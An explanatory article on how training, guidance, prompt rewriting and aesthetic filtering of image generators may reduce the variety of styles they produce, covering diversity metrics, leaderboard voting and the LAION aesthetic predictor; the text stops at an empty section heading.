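# Versatility and aesthetic tuning in image generators: how suppressing ugly outputs can narrow what a model produces

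## How image generators are trained, restricted and modified

An image generator, also called a text-to-image model, produces pictures from a written description called a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), users of that company's tools alone create 4 billion images a week. Generators differ in their versatility, meaning the variety of images they can produce. Developers put much work into making the typical picture attractive and preventing harmful ones. Some researchers object that this work also makes models produce fewer of the rough, blurred, abstract, bleak or deliberately ugly pictures that people have good reasons to want. Judging this objection requires knowing how a generator works and where its developers can change its output.

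### From noise to picture

The central design in the field is the diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into an image step by step. To train one, a developer mixes noise into a captioned image and has the network estimate how to separate the two. *NanoFLUX* (2026) describes a common variant called flow matching. The mixture is x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε, where x_0 is the image, ε is the noise and t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, t and the caption, and predicts ε − x_0, the direction from the image to the noise.

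Generating an image reverses this process. The program starts with random noise, computes the direction using the user's prompt in place of the caption, takes a small step back towards a picture, and repeats. Layout, dominant colours and the placement of objects appear in the network's first predictions, as *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) notes, and fine detail comes later. Many systems work on a compressed version of the image to save computation, then expand the result into pixels at the end.

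Each new draw of noise leads to a different picture, so a prompt defines a probability distribution over images, and each run of the program draws a sample from it. Suppose that "a portrait of an old man" yields 900 glossy photographs, 95 paintings and 5 harsh charcoal sketches in every thousand runs (the figures are invented). Suppressing a style means lowering its share. When charcoal sketches make up 5 in a thousand images, a user who asks for four pictures has about a 2% chance of seeing one, even though the model can still produce them.

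*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes deep generative models as a class in these terms, so the reasoning extends to generators of other designs. This matters because some companies have changed how their generators work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presented image generation built directly into GPT-4o as a different approach from the company's earlier DALL·E 3 series.

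### Guidance and negative prompts

Classifier-free guidance, or guidance for short, makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. At every step the program makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) gives the rule as ε(none) + s × (ε(prompt) − ε(none)), where s = 1 leaves the prompted prediction unchanged and a larger s moves the result further from the unprompted one.

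Stronger guidance makes images sharper and more faithful to the prompt, but also more alike. The program samples approximately from a distribution that gives more weight to images that strongly match the prompt and less to rarer kinds of image. In another invented example, the prompt "a horse" without guidance yields 80% clear horses and 20% smeared, half-abstract ones, which match the prompt half as strongly. If guidance weights each image by the cube of the strength of its match, the odds of a clear horse rise from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1, and the smeared horses fall from 20% of the output to 3%. Real samplers follow this arithmetic only roughly.

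Metzer, Elad and colleagues proved in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) that, for a fixed model, any gain in agreement with the prompt moves the output away from the distribution the model learned for that prompt, and each further gain moves it by a larger amount. They also found that standard guidance moves the output further than necessary for a given gain, and that some alternative methods do better. Guidance pushes images towards a blurred or ugly style, if the prompt names one, just as it does towards a beautiful style. It can therefore reduce default variety (how much the images differ when the prompt leaves the style open) while improving prompt obedience (how reliably a model delivers the style a prompt names).

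A negative prompt describes what the picture should not contain. During guidance, the program replaces the no-prompt prediction with the prediction for that description, so each step moves the picture away from the unwanted thing. Stating the exclusion in the ordinary prompt works badly. Guo and Du (2025) observe in *VSF* that a request for a scientist without glasses often produces a scientist with glasses. A user who wants a less polished picture can list "glossy" or "airbrushed" in the negative prompt.

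### The stages of training

Developers can first shape a generator's output by choosing its training data. They use data filters, which are rules that drop images from the training set before training. Some filters remove duplicates and broken files. Others remove sexual or illegal material, as Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX generators, did. Others discard images whose aesthetic score, a trained model's prediction of how much people would like an image, falls below a threshold.

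Developers then pretrain the model on a broad set of captioned images, sometimes billions of them. In the standard theory, as Lai and colleagues describe it, the measure of misfit between model and data becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a kind of image in the data. Pretraining on this principle pushes a model to give some probability to every kind of image in its training set, including ugly ones. It does not push the model to do so for images that a filter has removed. This stage produces the base model, which developers also call "raw".

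Developers then fine-tune the model, usually on a far smaller and more carefully selected set of images. The developers of Qwen-Image-2.0, a Chinese generator, change their filtering criteria from stage to stage and devote the fine-tuning stage to aesthetic quality, according to *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). They also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the network, to a tenth of its pretraining value to preserve what the model has already learned about the world.

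Preference tuning goes further in the same direction. People look at two images made for the same prompt and vote for the better one. Developers use many such votes to train a reward model, which scores an image together with its prompt, and then use the scores to tune the generator. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports the settings for two generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. In each round of training, the generator made 24 images for each of 48 prompts, and training ran for 150 rounds, or about 173,000 images. The training compares the scores of images made for the same prompt, then makes images like the higher-scoring ones more probable and images like the others less probable.

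Direct preference optimization, or DPO, tunes the generator directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. Developers can also combine the methods. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on a mixture of human and machine-made preferences, and finally tuning against a set of reward models. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a similar staged process, from the first data filter to the last step of tuning.

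Distillation then makes the model faster. A "student" model learns to reproduce in a few steps what its "teacher" does in many. According to Guo and Du, a model usually needs around 20 steps with a good sampler, and fewer than eight, sometimes one, after distillation. Developers can also distil guidance, so that the model makes one prediction instead of two. However, few-step models generally run without guidance, and ordinary negative prompts don't work without it, so users lose a way to control the image. When Guo and Du applied guidance to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo anyway, with a winter landscape as the prompt and "lake" as the negative prompt, the lake stayed and the colours became oversaturated.

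Guo and Du's method recovers part of that control by reversing the sign of the negative prompt's contribution inside the network. On 200 deliberately difficult pairs of prompts, it scored 0.420 for leaving out the unwanted item at its quality setting and 0.545 at its strong setting. Earlier methods designed for few-step models scored 0.320 to 0.380. But users need to alter how the model runs to apply the method, which a company's website does not normally allow.

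### The delivery layer

Companies that run a generator for the public place more software between the user and the model, including a component that rewrites prompts. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, gives an example in which the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the image has a "warm, heartwarming style". Programmers can read the revised prompt afterwards. Microsoft states that customers using the older DALL-E 3 on Azure, its cloud service, cannot switch the rewriting off.

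Other components check requests and results. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks the request against company policy and refuses violations before generation starts. A separate safety model then checks the text and images that go into the generator, followed by the finished picture, and blocks whatever it classifies as a violation. For an earlier model, gpt-image-1, OpenAI let programmers choose between standard and less restrictive filtering.

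None of this changes the generator's weights. A check removes pictures before they reach the user, and a rewritten prompt makes the model sample from a different distribution than the user's own words would have. Users notice a refusal but may well miss a softened prompt, because the resulting picture looks like what the model would have made anyway.

### Open weights and LoRAs

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the network does. If a company keeps them on its own servers, the generator is a central model, which only that company can run or change. If the company publishes them for download, anyone with suitable hardware can run the generator without a prompt rewriter, choose the strength of guidance, continue the training on other pictures and, where the licence permits, share the result. Licences also set safety conditions. Black Forest Labs requires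 users of its FLUX.1 Krea [dev] to apply filters or manual review, and may check known deployers at random. Krea, which published the weights of Krea 2 in June 2026, requires comparable safeguards but acknowledges that it does not control what others do with the model.

Downloading a model bypasses the delivery layer but does not undo the training. Black Forest Labs and Krea fine-tuned FLUX.1 Krea [dev] in several rounds to inhibit certain abusive uses, and the downloaded file includes those changes. Users have to start with the tendencies produced by tuning unless the developer also publishes a base model from an earlier point in training.

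The most common way to modify a downloaded model is with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that shifts the model towards a style or subject without retraining all of it. A layer whose weights form a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA leaves these numbers unchanged and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin grids of, for example, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. The two grids contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Users can load a LoRA, reduce its strength, combine it with others or remove it. They can also move it between related models. Krea, for example, trains LoRAs on its base model for use on its faster, tuned model.

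### The argument that suppression narrows a model

*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that tuning generators to one general standard of beauty overrides the intent of users who want "anti-aesthetic" pictures for artistic or critical purposes. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends this criticism to data filtering and guidance.

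1. Some legitimate styles score low on the measures developers use. Scores reflect the taste of the people who supplied the ratings, at the time they supplied them. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* offers Manet's *Olympia* as its example: a reward model trained on Parisian taste of the 1860s would have placed the painting below the average academic picture. That is a thought experiment, and the claim needs measurements on real images.

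2. Developers suppress what scores low. They can do it through data filters, through the choice of images for fine-tuning, through reward models, or through all of these together. How hard they press varies. Lee and colleagues, for instance, used quality scores in pretraining only to drop extremely poor images, but later fine-tuned on a small and highly aesthetic set.

3. The suppression follows the score and not the user's purpose. A data filter does its work before any user has asked for anything, and a score alone cannot separate a photograph that someone blurred by accident from one that someone blurred on purpose. Reward models are a harder case. They receive the prompt along with the image, so they could in principle give a high score to an ugly picture that a user requested. Here the claim holds only if general attractiveness outweighs the request in practice.

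4. So the model produces those styles less often, even on request. The words "even on request" carry most of the weight. A prompt that names a style changes the distribution from which the model samples, and a style that almost never appears by default may be common once somebody asks for it.

5. Users cannot easily get them back. With a central model, a user has little beyond the wording of the prompt, which the company may rewrite. With downloaded weights, a user can also try negative prompts, the base model if the developer has released it, or a LoRA, which can add a style that the training data lacked. Each of these takes hardware, skill and time, and a LoRA also takes a set of example pictures.

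## What versatility means and how it is measured against quality

The claim that suppression narrows a model depends on the words "even on request", so it helps to distinguish the styles a model produces by default from those it produces when asked for them. Both can be described by the probability P(style | prompt), which is the share of images in a given style among a very large number that the model generates from the same prompt.

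For an open prompt such as "a portrait of an old man", default variety is high when the probability is spread over many styles and low when nearly all of it falls on one. For the prompt "a harsh charcoal portrait of an old man", prompt obedience is the probability that the image is in charcoal. Tests that prompt for ugly images measure prompt obedience.

Coverage is whether any prompt will produce a given style. If a style has probability p under the best prompt available, the probability of getting it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.005, a user needs about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance. A claim that a model "can" or "cannot" produce a style therefore means little without the number of attempts.

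Three invented models show how the senses come apart:

| | Charcoal when the prompt leaves the style open | Charcoal when the prompt names it | Charcoal under the best prompt anyone has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 0.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Model C | 0.5% | 2% | 60% |

Someone who types short prompts and likes surprises would call Model A the most versatile, while an illustrator who specifies everything would choose Model B. Model C has adequate coverage but follows prompts poorly. It barely responds to the word "charcoal", yet it makes charcoal-style pictures once the user describes smudged black lines on rough paper.

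Real models show similar splits. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 everyday things, such as tables, birds and refrigerators, and 494 of their attributes, mostly colours, materials and types. A language model wrote 930 general prompts ("a table in a living room") and 14,641 specific ones ("a metal table in a living room"). A second model estimated how likely each picture was to show each attribute. The Does-It score, which measures default variety, is 1 minus the average imbalance between attributes under general prompts. The Can-It score, which measures how well a model follows prompts, is the average lead of the requested attribute over the alternatives under specific prompts.

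| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int (Meta, unreleased) | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues read these figures as a trade-off that grows with size. The pattern is not perfect, since FLUX.1-dev, the largest model, came last on default variety but only second on obedience. The models also differ in training data and design, so changing only the guidance of Flow-Int gives a cleaner comparison. Raising it from 2.0 to 7.5 lowered the Does-It score from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised the Can-It score from 0.261 to 0.315.

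A model that produces something by default may still struggle to produce it on request. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced birds with closed wings under general prompts but struggled when asked for them, and Flow-Int did the same with full refrigerators. The benchmark covers attributes of objects, not artistic styles. A perfect Does-It score also requires equal shares, although few users who type "an airplane" want as many military aircraft as passenger jets.

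### Old prompts in a new model

Complaints about lost range often mix the three senses, as Fernando Borretti's essay *Coarse is Better* (2025) does. Borretti had collected favourite pictures from early image generators, and a friend ran seven of the old prompts through Nano Banana Pro, a much newer generator from Google. Six of the prompts had originally gone to Midjourney v2 and one to DALL-E 2. Borretti concludes that the new models make better images but are "infinitely worse at making art".

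One prompt was for an alley in the Kowloon Walled City, a demolished Hong Kong slum, as painted by Eugène Boudin in 1895. Midjourney's picture looked nothing like the place, but Borretti found it beautiful, mysterious and true to Boudin. Nano Banana Pro produced a recognisable Chinese commercial street in muted colours. Another prompt was for a portrait of Ada Lovelace by Dante Gabriel Rossetti, "auctioned by Christie's". Midjourney produced a loosely brushed picture of a woman in deep greens, which Borretti thought looked like a Rossetti. Nano Banana Pro produced a photograph of a generic realist portrait in a gilt frame, hanging in a gallery with an auction book on a table.

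The essay's evidence is mainly about prompt obedience, and it is mixed. The new model followed the nouns in the prompts more closely, drawing the right kind of city and setting the picture in a museum when a prompt mentioned the British Museum. But in Borretti's judgment, it followed the painters' styles less closely. The essay contains little evidence on default variety, because nearly every prompt names a style and Borretti shows only one or two new pictures for each. The only evidence on coverage is one retry, in which Borretti added a request to make the Kowloon picture "coarse, impressionistic, vague, evocative, contradictory" and judged the result somewhat better but still drab. That is not enough to show that the model cannot produce the style.

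The comparison also favours the old models because Borretti picked their pictures as the best from weeks of heavy use, while the new ones seem to be first or second attempts. If 5% of each model's pictures are outstanding, someone who makes 40 and keeps the best has an 87% chance of getting an outstanding one, against 5% for someone who makes only one. The two models would look very different even if they were equally good.

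The prompts were also written for the old models. Phrases such as "trending on ArtStation" and "from the British Museum" were meant as loose hints at a kind of picture, but the new model interpreted the references to the museum and to Christie's literally. Borretti concedes the point about Christie's, and tried removing the ArtStation phrase from one prompt but didn't like the result any better. Finally, one person judged all the pictures and knew which model had made each one.

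Borretti claims that short, allusive prompts, which used to produce loose and suggestive pictures, produced literal ones in Nano Banana Pro, and that plainly asking for looseness only partly reversed this. Borretti also thinks the mistakes and contradictions in the old pictures made them compelling because they left room for the imagination. This complicates measuring versatility, since most measures of quality count mistakes as defects.

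### Measuring variety

The usual measures begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to a picture. Similar pictures get similar lists, so a program can treat pictures as points in space and compute the distances between them.

Precision and recall compare generated pictures with real ones. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced the pair because a single score cannot separate a model that makes realistic but monotonous pictures from one that makes varied but broken pictures. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, gave a simpler version:

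1. Take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures and compute their embeddings.
2. Around each real picture, draw a sphere that just reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Together these spheres approximate the region that real pictures occupy. Do the same for the generated pictures.
3. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside the real region. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside the generated region.

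A model that only makes flawless studio portraits of young women would have high precision and low recall when measured against a reference set of varied real pictures of faces. But recall depends on what that set contains. If it has no charcoal sketches, a model can lose the ability to draw them without any change in its recall. To measure how well a model covers rough or ugly styles, a researcher has to include them in the reference set.

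Other measures need no reference set. The simplest is the average similarity between all pairs of pictures in a batch made for one prompt. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that this average becomes less sensitive as variety grows. They propose the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different items would have the same variety as the batch. The idea comes from ecology, where researchers compute an effective number of species from how evenly a population is divided among them.

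For a batch of n pictures, the program fills an n-by-n grid with their pairwise similarities, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. It divides every entry by n and computes the resulting grid's eigenvalues λ, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy.

The calculation is simple when a batch consists of a few wholly distinct styles and the pictures within each style count as identical. The eigenvalues are then the styles' shares of the batch. With four styles at 25% each, the entropy is log 4, about 1.386, and the score is exactly 4. With shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the dominant style contributes 0.138 to the entropy and each of the others 0.150. The total is about 0.588, so the score falls to exp(0.588), about 1.8, even though all four styles are still present.

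| Large batch | Average dissimilarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 styles, evenly spread | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 styles, evenly spread | 0.75 | 4 |
| 8 styles, evenly spread | 0.88 | 8 |
| 4 styles, split 85/5/5/5 | 0.27 | 1.8 |

One weakness of the Vendi score is that it counts any difference the embedding registers, whether or not it relates to style. Friedman and Dieng prove that, for a batch made of completely dissimilar groups, the score is the effective number of groups multiplied by a weighted geometric mean of the scores within them. Suppose the glossy pictures in the 85/5/5/5 batch show three quite different poses, so that they score 3 among themselves. The whole batch then scores 1.8 × 3^0.85, or about 4.6, which is more than the evenly spread batch of four styles scores. Yet a person looking for a range of styles would prefer the evenly spread batch.

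The score also gives little weight to rare items. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes variants with an adjustable order and recommends a low order, between 0.1 and 0.5, for measuring diversity. At an order of 0.1, the 85/5/5/5 batch counts as about 3.7 styles instead of 1.8. A researcher who chooses a low order out of concern for minority styles can therefore reach quite a different verdict from one who uses the standard version. No variant can detect a style that never appears in the batch, and a style with a probability of 0.5% is absent from 96% of batches of eight. These scores measure default variety, and can measure coverage only if researchers also vary the prompts.

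In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, showed people two sets of images side by side and asked which was more diverse. In a pilot with known answers, people given no further instruction were right 27% of the time for sets of eight, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 53% when they were told which attribute to judge, such as the material of a chair, then to 78% when they were asked to count the different kinds before answering.

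In the main study, the Vendi score matched the human judges' choice of set in about 65% of comparisons, and in about 80% of those where the judges had counted a large difference. That is accurate enough to detect a model that makes nearly the same picture every time, but too weak to be a good basis for ranking two models that differ slightly. The result also suggests that people cannot reliably judge "diversity" when the term isn't specified further, so researchers studying lost styles have to ask judges about style specifically.

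*All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of precision-and-recall-type measures on artificial data with known properties. Every measure failed many of the checks. In one check, real and generated points lay on the surfaces of two spheres of different sizes, so they never overlapped and every measure should have been low. Earlier work had found that in high dimensions many measures get this right or wrong depending on which sphere is larger. A conclusion about a model's range is therefore safer when several different measures support it.

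### Trading variety against quality

The variety and quality of a model's images both depend on its settings. Suppose a guidance setting of 2 scores 8 for variety and 5 for quality, a setting of 5 scores 6 and 7, and a setting of 12 scores 4 and 6. There is no reason to use 12, because 5 scores higher on both measures. The other two settings form the Pareto front, where neither variety nor quality can be increased without reducing the other. Which of them is better depends on whether the user cares more about variety or quality.

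Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, drew Pareto fronts for four versions of Stable Diffusion: 1.5, 2.1, XL and XL-Turbo. They made ten pictures for each of 5,000 captions of everyday photographs, and repeated this at different strengths of guidance. They also varied how strictly a program discarded the pictures that matched the caption least. To measure consistency, they had a model answer questions about whether each picture contained what the caption mentioned. They measured diversity by the average similarity between pictures made for the same caption, and realism by each picture's similarity to real ones. They ran a second analysis with precision and recall.

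Consistency and realism tended to rise together, while diversity fell. The older versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.5 and 2.1, were at the most diverse end of the fronts. Stable Diffusion XL reached the highest consistency, at least 95%, but with less variety. XL-Turbo, a distilled model, was slightly more realistic than version 2.1 on the precision measure but much less diverse, which Astolfi and colleagues attribute to how its developers distilled it. Stronger guidance usually increased consistency and realism and reduced diversity, but in most cases realism stopped improving above a setting of 7.5. Discarding pictures that matched the prompt poorly had a similar but milder effect.

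They also tested the text-only models on objects from six world regions, with prompts such as "a car in Africa". The oldest model, 1.5, appeared on the fronts for every region. Newer models narrowed the gap between regions in consistency but widened it in realism, and they produced less diverse images in every region.

The study covers only open-weight models from 2023 or earlier, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also cannot isolate the cause, because versions of Stable Diffusion differ in size, architecture and training. Astolfi and colleagues note that closed filtering recipes make the effect of the data very hard to study. They do offer a reason to expect narrowing, which is that developers have mostly optimised these models for human preference, and one good picture can satisfy that goal.

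*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, extends the trend in one respect and contradicts it in another. The researchers indirectly tested thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. They had each generator make 500 pictures for each of 200 kinds of object, using only the object's name as the prompt. They then trained an image classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on real photographs. If a generator always produces the same sort of backpack, the classifier will fail to recognise other sorts.

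| Source of the training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 19.3% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% |

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures was right 97.9% of the time on new pictures from Qwen-Image, so it had learned them well, but they covered a narrow range. The newer models tended to put the object clearly in the middle of the frame against a blurred or plain background. Accuracy on real photographs doesn't measure variety alone, because errors in fine texture also reduce it, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues found such errors throughout. But a direct comparison of embeddings also suggested a lack of variety. Pictures from many of the poorly performing models were densely clustered in a small part of the region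 that real photographs occupy.

When the researchers followed each object name with a two- or three-sentence description of a real photograph, the outputs spread over much more of the region that real photographs occupy. The gain was largest for the models that had done badly with short prompts. These models had therefore lost default variety but kept much of their coverage, at least for ordinary photographic subjects. However, the user had to supply the variety with a different description for every picture.

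Albuquerque and colleagues found the opposite, with newer models ranking above older ones. Their 20 raters compared sets of eight pictures from five generators, covering 86 pairs of a thing and an attribute, such as the colour of apples. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, two of the newer models, were never significantly worse than any other, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 were never significantly better.

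The two studies may both be right. One measures whether a model draws red, green and yellow apples, and the other measures whether its pictures resemble the whole spread of real photographs, including composition and background. A model could vary the colour of the apples while making every one glossy, centred and softly lit. The studies also share few models, and some of the five in the Google DeepMind comparison are centrally hosted, so a prompt rewriter could add variety that the network itself lacks. Many open models released since 2022 seem to produce a narrower range of pictures from short prompts, but the evidence is weaker for newer generators in general.

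Under some definitions, the trade-off is unavoidable. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) defines satisfaction as the lowest reward that a distribution of pictures guarantees, and diversity as the set of pictures that remain possible. It proves that for a certain family of distributions, neither can improve without a loss in the other. Guaranteeing a higher minimum reward means ruling out the pictures that score below it, including bleak or blurred ones if their reward is low.

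Few systems operate at such a limit, and better methods can move it. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) plots the Vendi score against aesthetic scores for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and reports that a changed sampling procedure gives substantially more variety at competitive aesthetic quality. *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025) reports that users preferred the sets of pictures its method produced for both diversity and quality. So when a particular product loses variety, its developer may have been able to avoid the loss.

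### Why leaderboards miss range

Public rankings of image generators are based mostly on votes. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis collects them. Its site gives the same prompt to two randomly chosen models, and a visitor picks the image that better reflects the prompt. A formula then turns many such choices into one rating per model. Arena, which runs a similar voting site, uses the Bradley–Terry system, in which each model has a strength and its chance of winning is that strength divided by the sum of the two models' strengths. A version of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* with 1,195 points from 13,645 samples.

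Each vote compares a single picture from each model, so the votes don't measure how much a model's pictures differ from one another. As a result, a narrow model can come out ahead of a varied one.

Suppose that a prompt for a portrait leaves the style open, and that 70% of voters prefer glossy portraits and 30% prefer charcoal. Model X always makes a glossy portrait. Model Y makes a glossy one 70% of the time and a charcoal one 30% of the time, equally well. When both pictures are glossy, each model wins half of the votes. When Y's picture is charcoal, X wins 70% of them. X therefore wins 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 56%, of all votes. On the usual Elo scale that is a lead of about 42 points, more than the 24 points between first and third place on the leaderboard.

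If each user generates four pictures and keeps a favourite, as people often do, Model Y gives more users a picture in the style they prefer, even though it loses the vote. With Model X, the 70% who like glossy portraits get one, and the other 30% never get what they want. With Model Y, 99% of the first group and 76% of the second get at least one picture in their preferred style, or 92% of all users.

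Votes partly measure how well a picture follows its prompt. If a prompt asks for a smeared, underexposed photograph, a conscientious voter will choose the picture that looks like one. How much this affects the ranking depends on how many prompts ask for such things and on whether voters favor the picture that follows the prompt or the prettier one. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* lists quality, speed and price as what the company measures, and the company makes no claim there to measure range. The rating becomes misleading when developers or journalists treat it as a measure of overall ability. Voting on sets of pictures would remedy this, as the Google DeepMind study shows, but its raters took about half a minute per comparison and needed to know which attribute to look at.

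### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair test of whether one model is more versatile than another needs the same prompts for both. It measures default variety if the prompts leave the style open, and how closely the models follow a requested style if the prompts specify one. The prompts should not have been developed using either model. Borretti's old prompts favour Midjourney v2 because they were fitted to it.

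Each model must also get the same number of attempts, and either nobody should select the results or the same person should select from equally large batches. User effort is harder to equalise. A test could give each tester ten minutes per model to produce a described picture, rewording the prompt freely, and then count successes. This would measure coverage in a form that matters to users and distinguish a model that has lost a style from one that only needs different wording.

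The same guidance setting may affect two networks differently. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used 2.0 for their main models, which is reasonable, but running each model at several settings and comparing the fronts avoids the problem. This is often impossible with centrally hosted models, because the company fixes the guidance and may rewrite the prompt. A test of such a product measures the whole service, so it does not show whether the weights or the surrounding software caused a difference.

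Even a test that controls all of this can mistake errors for variety. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four setups of StyleGAN, an older face generator, and found that recall stayed high in one where nearly all of the faces were of low quality. As Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, unrealistic pictures that differ widely lie far apart, so the spheres around them grow large and include real pictures that the model never came close to reproducing. Their alternative draws the spheres around the real pictures instead and counts how many contain at least one generated picture. They call this "coverage", but it compares a model's pictures with a reference set and doesn't measure what the model can produce under some prompt.

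The Vendi score has no such safeguard, so a batch of six-fingered hands, melted faces and five-legged horses can score well because the images differ from each other. Pareto fronts have the same problem. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models via Pareto Frontiers* (2025) reports that a method called DeCoDi beat nearly all configurations of the other models on the two measured qualities. Because DeCoDi's images had visible flaws, the paper warns that such a front can favour models that are "metrically optimal but practically unusable".

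Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing their score with a measure of quality. This is sound advice for most purposes, but here it can be circular. If the measure of quality is an aesthetic score, it may discard deliberately blurred photographs along with melted faces, and the test will then show no loss of valuable images. A better filter is whether the picture matches the prompt, so that a blurred face fails for "a passport photo" but passes for "a blurry, frightening snapshot". It also helps to repeat the request. If the blur appears reliably when the user asks for it and not otherwise, it is a style the model can produce rather than a defect.

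## What aesthetic scores reward and what they filter out of training data

Developers who filter training data usually have one copy of each image, a caption that may be wrong, and a score that a program computes from the image alone. They cannot repeat a request to find out whether a blur is a style or a defect.

### Three kinds of ugly picture

People call a picture ugly for different reasons. It may contain a model error, such as a sixth finger or a melted face. It may be a technically poor photograph, with camera shake, bad exposure or heavy compression. Or its maker may have made it ugly on purpose. Expressionist painters distorted faces and used clashing colours to convey anguish, Dadaists pasted together crude collages to mock good taste, and photographers use motion blur and grain for effect.

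A score computed from the image alone can catch many model errors, such as melted faces, because they rarely appear in ordinary photographs. It can also catch technical faults, since software can estimate sharpness, brightness and compression. But it cannot distinguish accidental blur from deliberate blur when the two look the same.

A photograph often contains clues about whether its blur was intended. A photographer who follows a cyclist with the camera usually keeps the rider fairly sharp against a streaked background, while an accidental shake blurs everything. A program trained on enough examples of both could learn this difference, but it would still misjudge photographs that were meant to be blurred all over. A title or caption would often make the intention clear.

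Developers do not always try to separate atypical images from low-quality ones. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages of filtering and notes that extreme values on some of its measures often indicate "atypical or low-quality images". A threshold that excludes those values removes both kinds of image.

### How LAION built its aesthetic score

The best-documented aesthetic score comes from LAION, a non-profit whose LAION-5B dataset lists 5.86 billion images from the web with their captions. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that estimates how much people would say they like an image on a scale from 1 to 10.

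The program runs the image through CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, to get an embedding e of 768 numbers. It then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant b: score = b + w₁e₁ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈. The calculation doesn't use any caption, title or prompt.

A linear formula like this applies the same weights to every image. If one direction in the embedding corresponds to blur and lowers the score, a given amount of movement in that direction lowers the score of a picture of a dancer exactly as much as that of a passport photo. Blur can lower the score of one and raise the score of the other only if CLIP already encodes the two kinds of blur differently.

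Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, pieced together the predictor's history from blog posts, code and an unlisted video that they found through LAION's chat server. Schuhmann set the weights using three collections of rated images:

| Dataset | Images | Median ratings per image | Pictures | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 201 | Photographs from online contests | Members of the contest site |
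| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1 | AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1 | Logos from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Most of the AI-generated images and logos therefore have a score from just one person. Fifty volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings for the AI-generated images. According to that dataset's documentation, the volunteers were mostly Western and their taste leaned towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

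Schuhmann's own taste also shaped the result. Some more complex formulas predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann chose the linear one because its ranking of web images looked best, and also decided by eye how much weight to give each dataset. Schuhmann was open about this and asked for volunteers to improve the work. As of January 2026, according to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had not released a successor.

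### Which pictures score high

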